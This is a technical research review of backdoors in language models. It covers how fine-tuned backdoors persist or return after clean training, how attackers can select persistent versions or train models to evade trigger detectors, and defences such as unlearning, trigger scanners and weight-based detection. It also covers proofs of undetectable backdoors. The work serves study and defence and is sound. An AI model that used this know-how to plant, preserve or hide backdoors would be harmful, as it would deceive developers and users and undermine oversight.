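Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors fine-tuned into language models survived standard safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes from this that developers can't rely on post-training to clean a model that has already learned to misbehave under a certain condition. Huang and colleagues, who work on backdoored agents, describe the wider evidence on fine-tuning as a defence as mixed. The 2026 experiments support this more cautious view. Some fine-tuned backdoors withstand aggressive clean training, while others disappear after a short round of ordinary SFT, and nobody can yet reliably predict which ones will survive.

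### The Llama replication

Before 2026, several groups had tried and failed to build backdoors that survive ordinary SFT. They had used smaller models than the original work, with about 13 billion parameters, and trained the backdoors on fewer examples. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, co-written by Julian Stastny of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, therefore copied the original set-up as closely as possible. It planted backdoors in two of Meta's open chat models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The match wasn't exact, because the original work used Anthropic's own models and the researchers couldn't tell which optimizer had trained them.

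The trigger was a fixed string at the start of the prompt, which made the model repeat a hostile phrase instead of answering. Each question appeared twice in the training data, once with a normal answer and once with the trigger and the hostile phrase. Each 70-billion-parameter model was trained on about 470,000 examples, about 235,000 of them poisoned. Souly and colleagues had needed only about 100 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor by fine-tuning. All five backdoored models started with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

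The researchers then tried to stop the backdoors with two kinds of SFT. Both used prompts from a public instruction dataset and answers from a Qwen model, which wrote ordinary, helpful answers for one version and answered in the voice of a pirate for the other. Neither dataset contained the trigger. In most runs, the researchers trained only a LoRA adapter on top of the backdoored model. Training that badly damages a model will stop its backdoor too, so they also tested general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics, and counted a method as successful only if the model remained useful.

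In the table, "distilled reasoning" means that a model reasoned in a scratchpad before writing the normal answers in the poisoned dataset, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad. SOAP is an optimizer related to Adam but more complex.

| Backdoored model | Normal answers | Optimizer | After ordinary SFT | After pirate SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning | Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
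| Llama 70B | Plain | Adam | Still worked | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning | SOAP | Still worked | Stopped |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning | Adam | Still worked | Mostly stopped |
| Llama 8B | Plain | Adam | Still worked | Still worked |

Ordinary SFT failed against four of the five backdoors, which agrees with the original finding. But pirate training stopped or mostly stopped four of them, although it had nothing to do with safety. The researchers don't dispute the 2024 results, but they argue that the earlier work left out this kind of training, which they expect would have worked on the original models too.

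### Optimizer, reasoning and model size

In the original work, Hubinger and colleagues reported that distilled reasoning made backdoors more persistent, but in both Llama models it made them less persistent. The 8-billion-parameter comparison is less clean than the other, because the model with plain answers trained on 37 million tokens and the one with distilled reasoning on 127 million. The plain-answer model had the most persistent backdoor of the five, even though training on less poisoned data might be expected to weaken a backdoor.

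Backdoors also persisted better in the smaller Llama model than in the larger one. The researchers treat this as weak evidence about the effect of model size, since backdoors were fragile in other replications with small models. The original work compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, not SFT, so it doesn't settle the question.

The researchers tried to remove the most persistent backdoor with full fine-tuning instead of an adapter, and with learning rates too high for practical use. Full fine-tuning worked better than the adapter but still failed. At a higher learning rate, pirate training cut the ASR to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%. Ordinary SFT at the same rate had no effect on the backdoor.

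Each row of the table describes a single backdoored model, so some of the differences between rows could be due to chance. Later experiments by members of the same team, on 15 backdoors in the 8-billion-parameter model, give reason to suspect this. Distilled reasoning again didn't make backdoors more persistent, but SOAP's apparent advantage didn't extend to the other backdoors. Longer poisoning had helped backdoors persist in the 70-billion-parameter models, but it made no clear difference in these experiments. The researchers found no reliable pattern to which triggers or behaviours lasted longest.

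### Learning rate and lost ability

The effect of clean training depended heavily on its learning rate. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training stopped the backdoors in the 70-billion-parameter models within 32 steps. At 10⁻⁴, it took more than ten times as many steps and might never have worked on some models. The two-parameter model predicts only three times as many, so the larger gap is further evidence that drift in shared parameters weakens backdoors.

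Each step used about 80 examples, so the faster runs used fewer than 2,600 pirate answers. These were enough to suppress a backdoor planted with about 235,000 poisoned examples. Using many poisoned examples therefore doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will persist, even when the clean data never contains the trigger.

High learning rates also damaged the models. The researchers call the loss of ability fairly substantial and attribute it mainly to training on answers written by a different model. Pirate training hurt instruction following most, partly because a model that talks like a pirate fails tests that require it to repeat a sentence word for word. The researchers think further training could restore most of the lost ability without bringing the backdoor back. They didn't test this, and their attempt to undo the pirate style suggests it might be harder than they expect.

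### What happened when the pirate talked normally again

The backdoor returned when the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again. The new training data contained neither the trigger nor the hostile phrase, so the link between them must have remained in the parameters. This is one of the clearest cases of suppression in a language model.

The backdoor also returned when the researchers used full fine-tuning for the pirate stage and an adapter only for the return to normal speech. Its return therefore can't be explained only by the adapter leaving the original weights unchanged during pirate training. Full fine-tuning could change every weight that the backdoor used, but it still left enough of the link for the behaviour to come back.

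The two-parameter model can't reproduce this, because clean examples never raise b, the general tendency towards the bad behaviour. It also allows only two outcomes, good and bad, whereas a real model can give many different answers. The most likely explanation is that the two learned responses compete. On triggered prompts, the habit of talking like a pirate is stronger than the hostile phrase. Training the model to talk normally weakens that habit, so the hostile phrase is again the strongest response to the trigger. Nobody has checked this inside the network, for instance by patching activations before and after each stage.

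This result removes most of the method's practical value for developers. They would almost always have to remove the pirate style before release, and removing it revived the backdoor. The same could happen with more ordinary safety training. If the training stops a backdoor by teaching a distinctive way of answering, and a customer later fine-tunes the model to answer differently, the backdoor could return even though the developer found none in testing.

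### Backdoors that came back during training

Some backdoors returned without any change in the training data. The researchers took copies of each 70-billion-parameter model from six points in its poisoning and gave each copy ordinary SFT. In several of these 18 runs, the ASR fell sharply or reached zero early on, then rose again as the same clean training continued. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor started to return. Backdoors also returned at moderate learning rates, so unstable training can't be the whole explanation. Pirate training produced far fewer of these returns.

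The researchers don't know what causes this and found no way to predict or prevent it. Reporting the ASR only at the end of training, as is common, can therefore be misleading. A team that stopped at the low point would report that SFT had removed the backdoor, even though the backdoor would have returned with more training on the same data. Experiments on persistence should measure the ASR throughout training, and preferably for some time after it first reaches zero.

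### Backdoors that ordinary training stopped

Many fine-tuned backdoors are much more fragile. The Llama researchers also tested models that other people had built to imitate the original work, including one from the research group Cadenza Labs. Ordinary SFT removed the backdoor from all of them with very little loss of ability, whereas four of the researchers' own five backdoors had survived it.

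In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) tested plain backdoors in three small models. They fine-tuned each model to label film reviews as positive or negative, but to give a fixed refusal when a string of rare tokens appeared. They next trained each model on clean reviews, and then on programming and mathematics mixed with more clean reviews.

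| Model | ASR at the start | After clean reviews | After programming and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 100% | 70% | Below 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 87% | 4% | 2% |

The Llama result is better evidence of fragility than the drop to zero. The Llama backdoor had worked on 87% of triggered reviews and almost disappeared, while the backdoor that dropped to zero had worked less than half the time to begin with. The clean data was also unusually well matched to the backdoor, because training on the correct label for a clean review also affects how the model labels similar reviews with the trigger. General safety training rarely covers a backdoor's own task so closely.

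A small replication by an individual researcher, also titled *Sleeper Agents*, planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. After training on a thousand examples, 200 of them with the trigger, the backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. Training on another thousand, which included the trigger paired with normal answers, reduced that to below 1%. Because the second set directly corrects the link between the trigger and the backdoor behavior, the experiment shows what a developer who already knows the trigger can do. It can't support the researcher's tentative conclusion that models this small are too simple to keep a backdoor. Llama-3.1-8B, which is barely larger than the largest of them, kept one through much harsher training.

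### Survival under reinforcement learning

All the removal attempts so far used SFT. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, followed backdoors through SFT and then reinforcement learning in agents that fix software bugs. They planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models with 2,345 pairs of examples. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the agent issued a command that would leak passwords and keys. In this scenario, the attacker supplies the model and a developer then trains it on clean data.

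The developer's supervised fine-tuning ran for 3,000 steps, or nearly five passes through 5,000 records of successful bug fixes. Reinforcement learning then ran for 150 steps on 1,600 tasks, with full reward for fixing a bug and partial reward for a patch that resembled the right one. Each attack success rate comes from 100 triggered prompts with one answer each.

| Model size | ASR before clean training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
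|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT accounted for nearly all of the reduction in the backdoor behavior, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. The agents never issued the command on the 100 untriggered prompts during reinforcement learning. *Malice in Agentland* had found the same pattern in other kinds of agent, where rewards for completing tasks improved performance but had little effect on the ASR.

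The ASR rose in some tests. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the task, the 30-billion-parameter agent's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. This increase may be chance, since it is only about 1.5 standard errors with 100 prompts per test, treating the two tests as independent samples. In an earlier version of the experiment, in which the datasets for the different stages partly overlapped, the corresponding ASR for the 7-billion-parameter agent rose from 51% to 70%. That increase is less likely to be sampling error, but it comes from one training run. Zhan and colleagues do not establish what caused the increases or whether they would recur.

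Much more of the backdoor also survived SFT in that earlier version, with an ASR of 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 3-billion-parameter one. Few complete records appeared in both the attacker's and the developer's datasets, so duplication doesn't obviously explain the difference. Dividing similar data differently lowered the smallest model's ASR from 49% to 8%, which is another sign that a single persistence figure is weak evidence about backdoors in general.

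Reinforcement learning probably had so little effect partly because the agents almost never issued the command on clean tasks, as with RLVR on pretraining backdoors. The parameters also had little opportunity to drift, because the learning rate was at most 5 × 10⁻⁷, a hundredth of the rate in SFT, and there were a twentieth as many steps. These results show that a short run of reinforcement learning doesn't remove a backdoor that remains after SFT, but they don't show what the much longer runs at large developers would do. One of the Llama researchers, who posts as SebastianP, guesses that reinforcement learning would be much worse than SFT at training out backdoors, because it gives the model so much less information per answer. The Llama experiments didn't test this.

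More SFT helped only when the data was new. Zhan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model for another 3,100 steps on the same 5,000 records, and the ASR fell from 20% to 17%. Starting from a point near the end of that run, another 800 steps on the old records left the ASR at 16%, while 3,100 steps on 4,871 unused records lowered it to 2%. This fits the earlier explanation that a backdoor fades as training corrects errors on new text, since after many passes there is little left to correct in the old records. However, the new records were of failed bug fixes and that run was longer, so the difference may not be due only to the data being new.

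### What the experiments show about attackers

Researchers call a model with a deliberate flaw a model organism, after the mice and flies that biologists study. Anthropic's *Model Organisms of Misalignment* argued for building them because there was almost no strong empirical evidence about the most worrying failures of AI systems, such as models that deceive the people training them. Hubinger and colleagues' backdoored models belong to this line of work, and the results are relevant to two different problems, deliberate attacks and flaws that nobody planned.

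The model organism closely resembles a real attack, because someone who wants to release a backdoored model would do roughly what the researchers did. The Llama experiments show that an attacker could produce a backdoor that survives ordinary SFT and, in one case, every removal method the researchers tried that did not ruin the model. The fragile backdoors are only partly reassuring, because an attacker can build several versions, fine-tune each on clean data and release the one that lasts. Cui et al. and Zhan et al. both found that how an attacker trains a backdoor affects its persistence.

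However, an attacker usually doesn't know what training the developer will do later, and the results above depend heavily on learning rate, data and answer style. An unsophisticated attacker's plain backdoors may often fail. An attacker who can only plant text on the web has even less control, and can't choose the optimizer or supply hundreds of thousands of paired examples. The Llama results apply mainly to attackers who release weights or tamper with a developer's own training.

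### What they show about unplanned flaws

It is harder to say whether planted backdoors reveal anything about bad behaviour that a model picks up by accident. The argument for a connection is that clean training does little to correct a flaw that appears only under rare conditions, whatever caused it. The Llama researchers accept that the 2024 result is some evidence that a model with an undesirable goal could keep that goal by behaving well during training.

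One objection is that such a backdoor involves no goal. The model has learned to repeat a phrase after a string and doesn't work out when good behaviour would serve a purpose. *Compositional Threat Analysis* makes the related point that the 2024 study doesn't show deployed models becoming deceptive on their own. A planted flaw is also usually the last thing a model learned. One that developed over all of training might be more entangled with the model's abilities and so harder to remove. It might equally be weaker, since nobody would have reinforced it with 235,000 examples.

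In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the way a model organism is trained affects how easily its hidden behaviour can be found. They built 61 model organisms from two models with about 1 billion parameters, using seven training techniques, and searched for the behaviour with tools that read a model's internal activity. The results depended strongly on the technique, even after they controlled for how strongly each model showed the behaviour. The behaviour was often harder to find when they mixed it into a realistic stage of post-training than when they added it afterwards. They did not measure how long the behaviour lasted, but the Llama results suggest that persistence is just as sensitive to the training technique.

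Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* tested several existing sets of model organisms, most of which had unusual personalities or hidden quirks rather than backdoors. Most of the organisms followed instructions less well and had less consistent preferences than the models they came from. In one set, 15% of about 18,600 outputs mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from the training documents, often in reply to unrelated prompts.

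Critics replied that much of this was predictable. A developer of one set said the team had deliberately trained the models without reasoning, which probably accounted for their broken reasoning. Another commenter pointed out that scores on general knowledge had hardly fallen, and that a model trained to be poetic or flattering will naturally follow precise instructions less well. This commenter agreed that the quirks were too conspicuous for realistic tests of auditing tools. Zhan and colleagues' largest agent was more clearly damaged. It fixed 101 of 300 test bugs before the researchers planted the backdoor and 20 afterwards. A developer would probably notice such a loss, and the backdoor may not respond to later training as it would in an undamaged model.

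*Three types of model organism* separates worst-case models, built to be harder to fix than any real one, from models that imitate how flaws arise in practice, and it places backdoored models in the first group. If a removal method works on a model that really is harder to fix, developers have good reason to trust it on others. One commenter objected that a model organism can prove that a failure is possible but never that it is absent. The fragile backdoors partly support this objection. If ordinary SFT or training on pirate answers would have stopped the behaviour, the success of a more sophisticated method proves very little, so researchers need to try the simple methods first.

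The same article suggests building model organisms of a flaw in several independent ways and trusting the behaviour that recurs across them. By that standard, the evidence from fine-tuned backdoors is still limited. The five Llama backdoors shared a trigger and a behaviour, but they didn't all respond the same way to the same clean training.

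## Finding and removing a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

A developer who knows a backdoor's trigger can usually stop the backdoor with a little training on examples in which the trigger appears and nothing unusual follows. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, did this with about 200 such examples, spread over 20 training steps on web text. But most developers who worry about backdoors don't know the trigger, the triggered behaviour or even whether the model has a backdoor. They can try to disrupt a backdoor without finding it, or search for its trigger.

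### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Huang and colleagues tested a defence in which the defender plants a backdoor of their own and then unlearns it, hoping that any unknown backdoor will disappear too. The experiment had three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model to have an original backdoor, A, which stands in for the attacker's.
2. Fine-tune it again to have a second backdoor, B, with a different trigger and a different action.
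3. Unlearn B, using examples that pair its trigger with normal behaviour.

Steps 2 and 3 use no information about A. The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent that carried out simulated banking, office and everyday tasks. The triggers were locations, a range of internet addresses, languages and a formal writing style. The triggered actions included deleting a file and transferring money.

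The researchers carried out step 2 for 115 pairs of backdoors. B failed to take hold in 15 of them, so the reported erasure rate of about 56% refers to the other 100:

| Backdoor A after step 2 | Pairs | What the model did when it saw A's trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | Almost never performed A's action |
| Rerouted | 19 | Still recognised the trigger, but almost never performed A's action |
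| Partly survived | 10 | Sometimes performed A's action |
| Persisted | 15 | Performed A's action at least half the time |

A's trigger activated B's action, as "rerouted" suggests, at least half the time in only eight of the 19 pairs. In six of those eight, A and B had the same type of trigger, such as two languages. A never persisted when the types matched. The model also announced triggers of the same type with the same set phrase, so training on B may have changed what the model did after that phrase. A real attacker's backdoor wouldn't share a phrase with the defender's, and the defender wouldn't know which type of trigger to choose.

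Unlearning B in step 3 then stopped almost all the surviving backdoors. When the researchers taught the model to ignore B's trigger and do the user's task, A's attack success rate (ASR) ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they taught it to acknowledge the trigger but decline the harmful action, A's ASR ended below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. Many of these runs began with a backdoor that step 2 had already weakened or erased, so the counts make unlearning look more effective than it was.

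As described in the introduction, the model that learned to acknowledge B's trigger still recognised it every time, and Antoun and colleagues found a similar separation between recognising a trigger and acting on it inside Gaperon. To look for internal traces of A, Huang and colleagues used J-lens, a readout that estimates which output tokens the activations at each layer make more likely. In one backdoored model, the readout showed words related to the trigger in layers 24 to 35 when the prompt contained a triggering internet address. After steps 2 and 3, the model behaved normally on the same prompt, but some of these words remained among the readout's top ten. This is weak evidence that part of the backdoor survived, because before steps 2 and 3 the same kind of words had also appeared for a harmless address, on which the model behaved normally. The researchers had also calibrated the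 readout on backdoor training data, which may make such words more likely to appear.

How the attacker prepares the poisoned examples can affect whether a backdoor survives. The researchers took five of the most persistent backdoors and had a different language model write the examples. The new versions worked as well as the originals at first, but step 2 erased four of the five. The original versions had survived step 2 with an attack success rate of 54–77%.

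Planting several backdoors together also made them harder to erase. When the model had two to four, step 2 erased only 28 of 78 (36%). However, unlearning one of the original backdoors, which requires knowing its trigger, reduced the attack success rate of the others to below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. Among the exceptions, a backdoor that sent money after a request in French still worked every time.

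It's unclear how well this defence would work in practice. Huang and colleagues describe B as having a harmless response, but in their experiments they chose B's action from the same list as A's. A real defender would choose something harmless, which might disturb A less. The 56% includes any backdoors that ordinary fine-tuning would have erased without B. Planting a backdoor can also damage the model. At the default learning rate, two of the seven backdoors tested for this cut the agent's success on ordinary tasks to 4% or less.

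Lin et al. (2026) report better results for a similar defence in the published version of *Backdoor Collapse*. The defence lowered the attack success rate to an average of 4.4% across several models and tests, while ordinary accuracy changed by no more than 0.5%. However, a low average does not rule out a surviving backdoor. If 19 out of 20 backdoors were removed completely and the last still worked 88% of the time, the average would also be 4.4%.

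### When unlearning one backdoor stops others

Bouger and colleagues studied this spreading effect with a control for ordinary training. They used six models from three families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each had up to eight backdoors of four kinds, which switched the language to French or German, made the text positive or negative, produced one of two fixed sentences, or changed the text to upper or lower case. Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The researchers then unlearned one backdoor at a time, always starting from the same backdoored model, and tested the others.

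In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning any one of the German, upper-case and lower-case backdoors also stopped the French one. The control model, which trained for 20 steps on the same kind of text without any triggers, kept all its backdoors, so the effect must have come from learning to ignore a trigger.

The fixed-sentence backdoors, by contrast, still worked almost every time after the researchers unlearned other kinds of backdoors, although unlearning a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed-sentence backdoors rely on a broader or more robust mechanism, but they didn't test this explanation.

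The effect also occurred across training stages. Gaperon's French and German backdoors came from its original pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the others later. In the 8-billion-parameter version, unlearning either language backdoor stopped the other, and unlearning the later lower-case backdoor weakened both. A developer might therefore be able to weaken a pretraining backdoor by planting another one much later and unlearning it.

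Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that, because the triggers were similar, the model may simply have learned to ignore any run of three odd words. That can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed-sentence backdoors had the same kind of trigger and survived. But the results provide little evidence about whether unlearning a rare phrase would disrupt a backdoor that responds to a topic or a writing style.

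To study why some backdoors affected each other, the researchers measured how unlearning changed the network. For each attention head and MLP, let d_i be the average change in its activations after unlearning backdoor i, measured on prompts that contain the trigger for backdoor j. Let d_j be the same measure after unlearning j itself. The distance between the two sets of changes is

CASD = Σ |d_i − d_j|,

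where the sum runs over all the heads and MLPs. If unlearning i changes two components by 0.4 and 0.1, and unlearning j changes them by 0.3 and 0.2, the distance is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

Backdoor j usually kept working until this distance became small, and then its ASR dropped sharply. The rank correlation between distance and remaining ASR averaged 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models, and was 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. The measurements behind these figures come from successive steps of the same training runs, so they aren't fully independent. The distance also compares only the size of each change, so two changes in opposite directions can look identical. A defender can't use it to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires knowing j's trigger.

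Bouger and colleagues propose a kind of vaccination, in which developers plant harmless backdoors during pretraining and later train the model to unlearn them. Developers would still have no direct way to confirm that an unknown backdoor was gone.

### Searching for the trigger

A developer who finds the trigger can test the backdoor and train against it directly. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes an early contest to find triggers. The organisers planted a different jailbreak backdoor in each of five 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, using preference data that was 25% poisoned. For each model, teams had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible, as scored by a reward model.

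The combined score for the five models was 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the planted ones. The best of the 12 teams reached −33.4, which is 91% of that drop. The runner-up achieved 84% of the drop, and recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final punctuation mark. The weakest entries scored about the same as using no trigger.

Both leading teams compared the embeddings of the five closely related models. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token at a model's input. Tokens from a model's trigger tended to have unusual embeddings in that model, which greatly narrowed the search. A real defender is unlikely to have several versions of a model with different backdoors. The organisers had also told the teams that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

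For one model, the winning team found a string that produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger but shared no tokens with it. The string may have activated the backdoor in another way or worked as an ordinary jailbreak.

A newer approach uses the model's memory of its training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that they developed at Microsoft. It needs the model's files but no related models, training data or prior knowledge of the trigger:

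1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Backdoored models often reproduce parts of their poisoned examples.
2. Collect strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Rank pieces of those strings by how much they affect the model as a trigger would. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and different from normal, while the rest of the prompt pays it little attention.
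4. Add each of the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, that gave a fixed hostile answer after a trigger. It detected 36, or 88%. In the other five, either the trigger didn't emerge from the recurring strings or the ranking left it out of the top ten. In three of the model groups, the scanner found 67% to 100% of the backdoors, while BAIT, an older detector that also works only for fixed outputs, found 43% to 92%.

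The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a low false-alarm rate matters when most models are clean. Suppose one in 1,000 uploaded models has a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In 100,000 models, it would find about 88 of the 100 with backdoors but also raise 999 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

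Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger, and the scanner detected five. One of the successful candidate triggers looked nothing like the real one, but it more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Inexact triggers often work, which makes the search easier. In the smallest model, even a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could remove some of this advantage by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

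The last step still requires some idea of what bad behaviour might look like. The researchers used one score for repeated fixed answers and another for insecure code, and a different kind of backdoor might need a third. The method also depends on the model reproducing its poisoned examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues assumed that the backdoor came from supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether a model would reproduce a few hundred poisoned documents from a huge pretraining corpus.

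*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found much weaker leakage from a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and even that text wouldn't have activated it. The experiment used only one set of sampling settings and didn't run the full Microsoft scanner, but it suggests that models may leak a trigger more readily when it is a fixed phrase than when it is a topic and tone.

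Sometimes a developer knows which behaviour to look for but not what would trigger it. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this problem for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They searched for changes to a model's activations that produced the bad action, then compared those changes with known features to infer what they represented. The method recovered triggers from simple backdoors but failed in more realistic models.

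### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar searches for the trigger without running the suspect model, so the auditor doesn't have to elicit the backdoor behaviour. The auditor needs the original base model and about six clean fine-tuned versions of it. One clean version is the reference, and the others show how much fine-tuning normally changes the model's response to each token.

For one weight matrix, let ΔW be the suspect's weights minus the reference's. Let x_k be the input that token k produces at that layer of the base model, averaged over a few ordinary sentence openings. The size of the change in the layer's response to that token is

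s_k = ‖ΔW x_k‖.

High values of s_k are not enough to identify a trigger, because some tokens get high values in every fine-tuned version. The scores from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates how unusual the score is for that token:

z_k = (s_k − clean mean for k) / (clean standard deviation for k).

Suppose an ordinary token scores 20 in the suspect model, and its scores across clean models have a mean of 19 and a standard deviation of 2. Its z-score is 0.5. A trigger token that scores 6, with a clean mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, has a z-score of 8. The method calculates z-scores for every token in several early layers, takes each token's highest value, and returns the top token that consists of at least three letters.

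The top-scoring token belonged to the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors mentioned earlier. The same scores can also be used to test whether a model has a backdoor. At first, this test falsely flagged two of six clean models because their learning rate differed from the reference's. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the test still detected every backdoored model in that run.

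Khilar also used recovered tokens to suppress backdoors in six models. Deleting the token from incoming prompts lowered the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%, and editing the weights to block the token lowered it to 10%. In a separate comparison on 17 models, one pass of fine-tuning on clean data left the attack success rate at 99%.

Khilar tested the final version of the method only on models with up to about 500 million parameters, and every backdoor made the model agree with wrong answers to questions about capital cities. The rule for choosing a token excludes triggers made only of digits or very short words. If the trigger is a topic or writing style, there may be no single token to find. A backdoor learned in pretraining would also be difficult to find, because the base model already contains it, so subtracting one fine-tuned version from another would mostly cancel it out.

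This kind of analysis may work less well on larger models. Khilar cites a different detector that ranked backdoored adapters above clean ones every time in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only 65% of the time in a 7-billion-parameter model (chance is 50%). An attacker who knows how Khilar's method works can also train the model to evade it. In all eight models that Khilar trained this way, the method returned the wrong token, and the backdoor worked as well as before. The trigger still ranked first in at least one layer, so a longer list of candidates would have included it. Khilar didn't measure how many false alarms such a list would produce.

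### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Better detectors can't solve the problem in every case. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. Let h be an honestly trained model and h′ a backdoored one. For a test D that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, the backdoor is undetectable if

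|P(D(h) = 1) − P(D(h′) = 1)|

is negligible for every efficient D. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The definition has two versions. In the black-box version, the tester can only give the model inputs and observe its outputs. In the white-box version, the tester can also inspect all the weights.

The black-box construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a checker to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the model's answer if the signature is valid. Without the key, finding an input with a valid signature is infeasible if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography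 assumes they exist. Someone who inspected the weights might notice the checker, but still couldn't find an input that activated the backdoor.

The white-box construction applies to a much simpler type of network, with one hidden layer whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. The attacker runs the standard training algorithm on clean data but chooses those random numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern. Distinguishing them from truly random numbers would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another single-layer network, based on the assumed difficulty of sparse PCA.

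*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended white-box undetectability to a large class of deeper networks. The honest and backdoored models in its construction have almost the same probability distribution, so even a tester with unlimited computing power would do little better than guess which is which. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs. This differs from the trigger-and-response links described in this report, but it shows that inspecting every weight may not be enough to find a backdoor.

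Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that there is no general guarantee that further training will remove a backdoor. Anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent never changes its weights, whatever the training data. A developer who tried to fine-tune such a network would probably notice that the training had no effect.

These constructions require control over the model's weights or the random numbers used in training, and someone who only plants text on the web has neither. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors from poisoned data would probably be detectable, because statistical methods can often find traces of the poison.

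Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more formal reason why learned backdoors are different. Let V(x) be 1 if input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains a model on a set S of examples labelled according to V. Now define a classifier h that checks whether the trained model shows the triggered behaviour:

h(x) = 1 if Train(S) shows the behaviour on x, and 0 otherwise.

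If the backdoor works on 95% of triggered inputs and stays inactive on 95% of others, then whether it activates correctly indicates whether the trigger is present on at least 95% of inputs. Training that plants the backdoor therefore also teaches the model to recognise the trigger. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the trigger rule just as accurately. It also follows that poisoning can't plant a backdoor whose trigger rule no efficient algorithm can learn.

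Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. One secret rule checked whether the number in a certain position was large. The other combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's and defender's models had these accuracies on new inputs:

| Secret rule | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
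| All 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Guessing would give 50%, so neither side learned the harder rule. The attacker's models classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many of those examples without learning a rule that worked on new inputs.

The proof assumes that information about the trigger reaches the model only through the labels, and that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. It therefore doesn't cover attacks that optimise the text of the poisoned examples, such as the indirect attacks described earlier. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that achieves cryptographic hardness this way, but the proof doesn't rule one out.

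The proof also assumes that the defender already has examples labelled as triggered or untriggered, which most defenders lack. A few triggered examples might be enough to identify a trigger that is a fixed string, but finding the first one by blind guessing is impractical. Kaneko used an existing search method to generate possible triggers and labelled them by the model's response. This worked about as well as using true labels when the trigger was one string or a pair that had to appear together. When the trigger required ten strings, most runs failed to recover the rule accurately from 10,000 examples. The search also relied on knowing which output to look for, which a developer checking an unfamiliar model wouldn't know.
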